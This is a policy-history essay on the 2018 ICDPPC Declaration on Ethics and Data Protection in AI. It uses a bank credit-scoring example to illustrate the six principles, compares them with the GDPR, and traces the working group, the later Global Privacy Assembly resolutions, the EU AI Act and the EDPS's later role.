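The ICDPPC's *Declaration on Ethics and Data Protection in Artificial Intelligence* (2018) lists the CNIL, the EDPS and the Italian authority as its authors. The 14 co-sponsors were the authorities of Argentina, Belgium, Canada, Germany, Hong Kong, Hungary, Ireland, Mexico, Norway, the Philippines, Poland, Québec, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Eleven of the 17 sponsors were European, four were from the Americas, two were from Asia and none were from Africa, where the discussion had begun.

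The sponsors proposed the text, but the International Conference as a whole adopted it. Digital Watch's *Data protection and privacy commissioners adopt declaration on ethics and AI* attributes the adoption to authorities "from over 15 countries", which seems to confuse the sponsors with the full conference.

Sources differ on how many people attended. The ICDPPC's communiqué on the closed session gives 236 delegates from 76 countries. The EDPS annual report gives 206 delegates from the same number of countries, while its press release gives 350 accredited members and observers. These figures don't measure support for the declaration, because observers cannot vote and each country has one vote regardless of how many delegates it sends. The ICDPPC's official summary of decisions (2018) records that the members adopted the declaration but gives no vote count.

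The public session followed on 24 and 25 October in the chamber of the European Parliament. Of the 1,132 people registered, 427 came from companies and 131 from non-governmental organisations. Tim Cook, the chief executive of Apple, called for a digital ethics in his keynote. According to the EDPS, he also acknowledged that Apple and other powerful developers were responsible for making technology serve people.

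### The six principles applied to a loan

Suppose a bank buys a credit-scoring model from a software company, which trained it on records of past loans. The bank refuses loans to anyone who scores below a fixed cutoff. All six principles apply to this example, though it is not in the Declaration.

The first principle is fairness and respect for human rights, and it covers everyone who designs, develops or uses AI. The regulators repeated the rule of purpose limitation for data and wanted organisations to keep the AI system to its original purpose as well. The bank would have to ask whether it may feed customers' everyday payments into the model. It should also hesitate before using credit scores to choose between job applicants. The regulators also wanted organisations to consider AI's effects on groups and society. The bank could predict every applicant's risk accurately and still refuse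 loans to most shopkeepers in a poor district, which might then lose its shops. Under the same principle, the regulators recognised a need for "delineation and boundaries on certain uses".

The principle of vigilance and accountability applies to everyone in the chain, from the software company to the bank. The regulators asked for audits, continuous monitoring, impact assessments, education and research. A model trained on data from years of steady employment may misjudge borrowers in a recession, so the bank should keep comparing the model's scores with actual repayments and report failures to the supplier. The principle mentions independent ethics committees as one possible form of governance, but the regulators did not specify any powers for them, such as the veto that Véliz would soon propose.

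The principle on transparency and intelligibility applies mostly to organisations that run AI systems, though it also asks public and private funders to pay for research on understandable AI. Explanations should suit their audience. A refused loan applicant needs the main reasons in plain language, while an auditor needs error rates and details of the training data. If a chatbot takes the application, the bank should tell customers that they are dealing with an AI system. The preamble warns that decisions nobody can explain raise "fundamental questions of accountability". But the principle only says that transparency "should be improved", so a bank could keep using a model that nobody understands.

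The "ethics by design" principle is addressed to designers and developers. It mostly covers privacy by design and by default, so that safeguards work without the user having to switch them on. The software company might remove names from the loan records and drop any information the model does not need. It should document the expected effects on individuals and society at the start and again as the system develops. It should also set requirements for fair use, which could include a limit on the gap in approval rates between groups.

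Individual empowerment depends on the organisations that hold data and the lawmakers who create rights. Where the law provides for it, a loan applicant, for example, should be able to see the data a bank holds about them, object to its use or have it erased. The regulators also wanted people to have a right not to be subject to significant decisions made solely by a machine or, where that right does not apply, a right to challenge the decision. They wanted the right to object or appeal to cover technologies that influence people's opinions or personal development as well, which is more relevant to news feeds than to loans.

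The last principle, on reducing unlawful bias, involves those who must respect human rights law, research funders, organisations that make automated decisions, and bodies that write guidance. If the bank's loan officers used to turn down creditworthy women, a model trained on their decisions may do the same, and because the bank never lends to the women it refuses, it never finds out that they would have repaid. The EDPS had described this kind of vicious circle in its Marrakesh paper. The regulators asked for research into technical remedies and for reasonable steps to keep data accurate, up to date and as complete as possible.

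The word "unlawful" limits this principle, which is surprising in a declaration on ethics. Buttarelli's central argument was that lawful practices can be wrong, yet the principle does not apply if the law allows a bank to score people by postcode. The fairness principle might apply, since it covers effects on groups, but it does not define how large an effect is acceptable.

### What the GDPR already required

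For a European bank, much of this was already law. The main overlaps and additions are as follows.

| Subject | Already in the GDPR | Added by the Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | No incompatible reuse of personal data (Article 5) | The AI system should also keep to its original purpose |
| Design | Controllers must build in data protection (Article 25) | Developers should also set requirements for ethical and fair use |
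| Impact assessment | Controllers must assess high risks to people's rights and freedoms (Article 35) | Assessments should include effects on society |
| Disclosure | People are entitled to information about the logic of certain automated decisions (Articles 13 to 15) | People should know when they are interacting directly with an AI system |
| Automated decisions | Limits on significant decisions made solely by machine (Article 22) | People should be able to challenge a decision where those limits do not apply |

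The right to challenge a decision adds less for customers of a fully automated bank than for people whose loan officer looks at the score and then makes a real decision. Article 22 covers only decisions made solely by machine. It allows them when they are necessary for a contract or based on explicit consent, but in those cases it already requires the organisation to let people contest the result and have a human intervene.

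The attention to groups is a larger step. The shopkeepers in the poor district might each have an accurate score and no individual complaint under data protection law. The regulators at least named the problem of collective harm in the declaration, and Buttarelli told the public session the next day that the GDPR had less to offer on it. They also addressed designers and suppliers directly, which met the concern in the Marrakesh paper that the law applied mainly to controllers.

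The Declaration could also offer more outside Europe than a comparison with the GDPR suggests. The GDPR does not govern a purely domestic bank in Mexico or the Philippines, whose authorities both co-sponsored the Declaration. A principle that repeated European law could still set a higher standard for such a bank than its national law did. But the Declaration often protects rights only "where applicable", so it does not give a right to erasure to people who lack one under their national law.

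### What the text leaves open

An applicant refused credit cannot sue the bank for breaking the Declaration, because it creates no legal duties. It is also hard to apply as guidance, because the regulators wrote that accountability "should be ensured" and empowerment "should be promoted", mostly without saying by whom. If the credit model goes wrong, the bank can blame the software company for the design, and the company can blame the bank for how it used the model. The Declaration's phrase "collective and joint responsibility" does not settle which of them has to compensate the applicant.

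The declaration sets no thresholds either. The bank is supposed to audit its model, but the regulators did not specify how often, or how many errors are too many. If the model approves 70% of one group and 60% of another, the bank cannot tell from the principles whether the gap is acceptable. Safeguards should be "proportional to the type of system", but the regulators did not sort systems into types.

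The regulators also did not rank the principles, which can conflict because the one on bias calls for complete data while those on privacy favour holding less. The bank may need to know its customers' ethnicity to check whether its model treats ethnic groups differently, but privacy by design would normally lead it to avoid collecting such sensitive information. The regulators recognised this difficulty soon afterwards, since the work programme in ICDPPC's *Report on 2019 Activities / 2019-2021 Forward Looking Plan* (2019) included an analysis of it.

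The declaration prohibits no specific use of AI, which is its most striking omission. In the preamble, the regulators express concern that governments or others could combine AI with mass surveillance to curtail fundamental rights, and in the fairness principle they accept that some uses need boundaries. But they do not rule out even facial recognition in public places. Within months, Buttarelli would suggest a possible ban on it.

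Some of this vagueness was needed to get authorities with very different laws and powers to agree. A body that cannot impose penalties also has less reason to write precise rules. The declaration does meet one of Wagner's criteria that Buttarelli's speech did not, because it lists principles and ties them to human rights. But a bank could adopt all six principles, change very little and still claim to follow them, which is the danger Wagner had in mind.

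The principles also cover "any" creation, development or use of AI, including systems that process no personal data, such as one that detects faults in machine parts. Data protection authorities generally have no power over such systems, so other regulators would have to act on the principles there.

### The call for common principles and the working group

The regulators presented their six principles as a contribution to common governance principles on AI. They called for these to be set at international level because the technology crosses borders and "may affect all humanity". They wanted governments, companies and other interested parties to take part, along with the International Conference, which should work with competition, market and consumer regulators. The declaration does not specify which international body should draw up the principles or by when.

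The Conference also set up a permanent working group on ethics and data protection in AI. The group was to write further guidance to accompany the principles, promote understanding of and respect for them among governments, standards bodies, designers, researchers, companies and ordinary users, and report regularly to the Conference. Under the Conference's rules, participation was voluntary. The group's mandate did not include hearing complaints, investigating companies or checking whether the regulators themselves applied the principles.

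The Public Voice, an alliance of non-governmental organisations and individuals, used the Brussels conference to launch twelve principles of its own. In *What do we learn from Machine Learning?*, Buttarelli described them as extending and complementing the regulators' six. The regulators opened the Declaration to public consultation only after adopting it, so the replies could inform the working group's guidance but not change the adopted text.

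## What followed from the declaration after 2018

Bitkom, the association of Germany's digital industry, was among those who commented on the adopted Declaration. It welcomed the text and the permanent working group. It also asked for a balance between enabling the use of AI and developing it responsibly, arguing that AI could improve almost every area of daily life. The Declaration created no legal duties, so an industry body had little reason to object. The regulators kept the wording, and in 2025 the working group still linked to the October 2018 text.

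Many AI principles of those years use the same vocabulary as the Declaration, so its influence is easy to overestimate. The evidence of direct influence is strongest where regulators cited the Declaration or where the working group it created produced the work. Other texts share authors or ideas with it, and some only resemble it.

### The working group

The working group began in early 2019. The Global Privacy Assembly's *Working Group on Ethics and Data Protection in Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025) lists 38 member authorities besides the CNIL and the EDPS, which co-chair the group with the Hong Kong and Korean authorities. Four members are African, whereas the Declaration had no African sponsor. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the Council of Europe are observers, and the EDPS runs the secretariat.

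The group was slow to produce results. Its members agreed on a work programme in Tirana in 2019 and chose people to lead each part in February 2020, just before the pandemic took up their time. After the 2021 meeting they cut the plan to four priorities, according to the Global Privacy Assembly's *Working Group on Ethics and Data Protection in Artificial Intelligence Report* (2023). One lasting product is a collection of policy documents on AI, but it is open only to members and observers of the regulators' conference, not to the designers, companies and ordinary users the group was supposed to reach. The group reported no direct outreach in 2023, although some members had described its work at public events.

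Lack of staff was part of the problem. The Global Privacy Assembly's *Working Group on Ethics and Data Protection in Artificial Intelligence Report* (2024) describes a plan for an interim report on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content). The group needed one lead author and five contributors but could not find them. The French and Korean authorities sent out a survey instead. Sixteen members replied, and only a few had done any specific work on the subject.

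Two other projects had no leader in October 2024 and still had none in July 2025, so the group moved them to its next work plan. Regulators had called for audits of AI systems in 2018, and one of the two projects was to compare the members' ability to carry them out. The British, German and Kenyan authorities had offered to take part, but nobody had offered to lead.

The other project concerned discrimination in insurance and the use of sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. It was close to a topic the group had planned to analyse since 2019, the conflict between checking for bias and collecting less data. Insurance was also where the Ethics Advisory Group's idea of a "scored society" was easiest to test. A joint position from regulators would have been more useful on these issues than another general principle.

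### The resolutions on AI

The working group had more success drafting resolutions. The International Conference became the Global Privacy Assembly after its 2019 meeting, and by 2025 it had more than 140 member authorities from over 90 countries, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *GPA 2025* (2025). The assembly's official list, *Adopted Resolutions*, includes seven resolutions on AI or facial recognition from 2020 to 2025. The regulators adopted two more on AI in November 2026.

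| Year | Subject | Relation to the Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Accountability for AI | Direct descent: the regulators cite it in their opening paragraph |
| 2020 and 2022 | Facial recognition (two resolutions) | Shared authorship: the same conference adopted them |
| 2023 | AI in employment | Direct descent: the working group prepared it |
| 2023 | Generative AI | Direct descent: the working group proposed it |
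| 2025 | Human oversight of AI decisions | Direct descent: the regulators quote it, and the working group prepared the text |
| 2025 | Personal data in AI training | Shared authorship: the Australian authority submitted it |
| 2026 | AI in education | Shared authorship: the same conference adopted it |
| 2026 | Agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks on their own | Shared authorship: the same conference adopted it |

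Every resolution of the conference shares an author with the Declaration, so shared authorship is the minimum.

The Global Privacy Assembly's *Adopted Resolution on Accountability in the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) fills some of the gaps in the 2018 text. In 2018 the regulators had written that accountability "should be ensured". In 2020 they urged organisations to consider 12 measures, including testing a system before use, keeping records, disclosing the results of impact assessments, setting up channels for whistleblowers and being ready to prove compliance to a regulator. An organisation should also name a person who handles concerns about automated decisions and can have those decisions re-examined.

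To prepare the resolution, the working group ran a survey, which 38 authorities answered. Of these, 68% had no law or guidance specifically on accountability in AI, and the same share thought that changing the law was the most important thing governments could do. The regulators therefore encouraged governments to consider new legislation, which they had not done in the six principles.

They also changed the wording between the survey and the resolution. In the survey they asked about assessing and disclosing the "ethical impact" of an AI system, but in the matching measures of the resolution they referred to its impact on human rights. The new wording is closer to what Wagner wanted. It also narrows the role that Buttarelli claimed for ethics, although in another measure they asked organisations to discuss the wider social and economic effects of AI.

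Most authorities in the survey thought it important to hold organisations liable when an AI system fails, but the regulators did not include liability in their 12 measures. They addressed the measures to organisations that "develop or use" AI without dividing the work between developers and users, so a bank and its software supplier could still blame each other for a faulty credit model.

The 2023 employment resolution took up a subject that Buttarelli had illustrated with warehouse workers under constant tracking. In a 2022 survey, many authorities told the working group that monitoring and hiring were the riskiest uses of AI at work. Some proposed banning or restricting certain uses, while others preferred guidance for employers. In the resolution, the regulators stressed that workers should be able to get a recorded, meaningful human review of an employer's decision.

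The Global Privacy Assembly's *Resolution on meaningful human oversight of decisions involving AI systems* (2025), which addresses what makes a review meaningful, is the strongest case of a text that descends directly from the Declaration. The Canadian authority submitted it for the working group. In it, the regulators quoted the Declaration's aim of "overall human control", which they had stated in 2018 without explaining how anyone would exercise that control.

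Suppose the bank's loan officers see each applicant's score and formally make the decision. They have two minutes per case, do not know how the model works, and get a bad appraisal if they overrule it too often. This oversight is hardly meaningful under the 2025 resolution, by which an overseer needs the power to disagree without fear of punishment, a clear role, enough knowledge, enough time, and a chance to act before the decision does harm. The regulators also advised organisations to judge overseers by how carefully they work, not by what they decide. A bank can test its officers by inserting wrong decisions to see whether they notice.

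The regulators pointed out that some laws restrict fully automated decisions, and that a decision without meaningful human oversight counts as fully automated. A European customer whose loan officer simply accepts a computer's score could then rely on the GDPR's protections against solely automated decisions. The resolution does not create that right, but it gives regulators a common test for deciding when a human is meaningfully involved. The regulators added that oversight is not an adequate remedy for a badly designed system. The US Federal Trade Commission, a member of the working group, abstained.

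The facial recognition resolutions cover a technology for which the Declaration set no limits. In 2020 the regulators restated general principles such as fairness, according to the Michael Dukakis Institute's *CAIDP Update Privacy Commissioners Adopt Resolutions on AI, Facial Recognition*. The 2022 resolution is about the "appropriate use" of personal information in facial recognition, which implies that some uses are acceptable. A Canadian report published around the same time went further, calling for a moratorium on use by police and companies unless the privacy commissioner approved, according to Biometric Update's *Global data privacy regulators set resolution on facial recognition at annual meeting*.

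The Australian authority submitted in its own name the Global Privacy Assembly's *Resolution on the collection, use and disclosure of personal data* (2025), which covers training data. The regulators affirmed that privacy law applies to AI training and warned against indiscriminately collecting public personal information from the internet without a lawful basis, according to Bermuda's privacy regulator, PrivCom.

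The regulators met in Brussels again in November 2026, as the Guernsey Press' *ODPA at Global Privacy Assembly* (2026) reports. They adopted 11 principles for AI in education, which CNIL's *AI and Education* summarises. Several of these, including purpose limitation, privacy by design and transparency, overlap with the 2018 Declaration, but data protection law had contained them long before it. The newer elements, such as the priority given to the child's best interests and the attention to supplier contracts, are specific to schools.

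### Other AI principles and the AI Act

The Declaration's influence is much harder to find outside the regulators' conference. When Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena compared 84 sets of AI guidelines in 2019, they found convergence on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. Because these principles were so widely shared, a text that resembles the Declaration may not have been influenced by it.

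The Universal Guidelines for AI, twelve principles that the Public Voice launched at the Brussels conference, share ideas with the Declaration. The two texts appeared in the same week, so the overlap more likely reflects common concerns than borrowing. The Guidelines went further than the Declaration, which prohibited nothing, by calling for a ban on secret profiling and on governments giving each citizen a general-purpose score.

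The European Commission's expert group on AI published its guidelines for trustworthy AI in April 2019. The guidelines also share ideas with the Declaration, but the Commission had appointed the experts in June 2018, four months before the Declaration. One of them, Luciano Floridi, had helped write the Ethics Advisory Group's report. His membership links the expert group to Buttarelli's initiative but not to the Declaration itself, and it shows only that ideas could have passed from one group to the other.

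The OECD's principles of May 2019 resemble the Declaration in calling for transparency and accountability. In their 2020 resolution, the regulators listed the OECD and the Commission among many bodies producing AI guidelines. They noted that accountability and a "human-centric approach" were common themes, but claimed no credit for either. By 2025 they were borrowing from the OECD, citing its recommendation in support of human oversight.

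The EU's AI Act of 2024 is the most important of these texts because it is binding. It requires providers to make sure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, as the Declaration had recommended, and it requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The Act resembles the Declaration, but lawmakers credited the expert group's guidelines in the Act's introductory paragraphs and did not mention the Declaration. They also sorted AI systems by risk and banned some practices outright, including certain kinds of social scoring, both of which the regulators had avoided in 2018. On prohibitions, the Act is closer to the campaigners' text than to the regulators'.

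The EDPS could influence the Act more directly, as official adviser to the EU's lawmakers. In June 2021 it joined the national data protection authorities in calling for a general ban on AI that recognises people's faces and other features in public places. This was a specific demand about a bill, unlike anything in the Declaration. Lawmakers adopted a narrower rule that restricts live facial recognition by the police and allows exceptions.

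### The EDPS after Buttarelli

At the end of the Brussels conference, Buttarelli had promised to continue the debate. According to the EDPS's *Ethics* page, the office announced six #DebatingEthics webinars in February 2019, which would be open to anyone and later released as podcasts. It gave provisional subjects for three: ethics and the law in February, the future of work in April, and the environmental impact of new technologies in July. The last two continued themes from his October speech.

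Buttarelli died in August 2019. In November an association of privacy professionals published Privacy 2030, a manifesto that his colleague Christian D'Cunha had prepared from Buttarelli's ideas. Wojciech Wiewiórowski, Buttarelli's Assistant Supervisor, succeeded him in December.

Under Wiewiórowski, digital ethics stopped being a separate programme. In December 2026 the EDPS described itself on its website as the EU's "independent data protection and AI authority". It grouped its work under headings such as supervision, advice, the AI Act and technology monitoring, with no heading for ethics. The office still co-chairs the working group, which has kept "ethics" in its name, but the group's recent projects are mostly about compliance.

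The office's guidance shows the change in approach. In June 2024 the EDPS published advice for EU institutions on generative AI, which it revised in October 2025. It covers practical legal matters, such as how to tell whether a system uses personal data and what legal ground an institution needs. According to the National Law Review, later guidance on managing AI risks includes evaluation metrics and checklists for each phase of developing or buying a system. The Ethics Advisory Group had refused to write a checklist, and the EDPS partly met its objection by warning that its list of controls was incomplete and that each institution must still assess its own risks.

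Enforcement also became more prominent. The EDPS's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) highlights an investigation into the European Commission's use of Microsoft 365 and audits of large databases for visas and asylum. In cases like these, the EDPS can order an institution to change its practices, a power the Declaration's principles did not give it.

The AI Act added to those powers. It makes the EDPS the market surveillance authority for EU institutions, so the office checks whether their AI systems comply. The EDPS also becomes a notified body, which assesses certain high-risk systems, according to its *Towards trustworthy AI in the EU public administration* (2026). Under certain conditions it can fine an institution that breaks the Act, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Act* page. The office set up an AI unit in October 2024 and ran a voluntary survey of the AI systems institutions use,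 according to EU Law Live. It has also started a pilot "sandbox" in which institutions can test systems under its guidance.

These powers apply only to EU institutions, so they do not cover most of the practices that troubled Buttarelli. Lawmakers have also postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into products, according to Eunews. Wiewiórowski told Eunews that he could not be happy about the delay but accepted that some of the changes were necessary.

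His own position was also unsettled. In October 2026 Ulrich Kelber (2026), a former German federal data protection commissioner, complained that the Supervisor had served only as a caretaker for two years. The European Parliament and the Council could not agree whether to give him a second term or appoint a successor. Kelber thought this was damaging an authority that was supposed to be independent.
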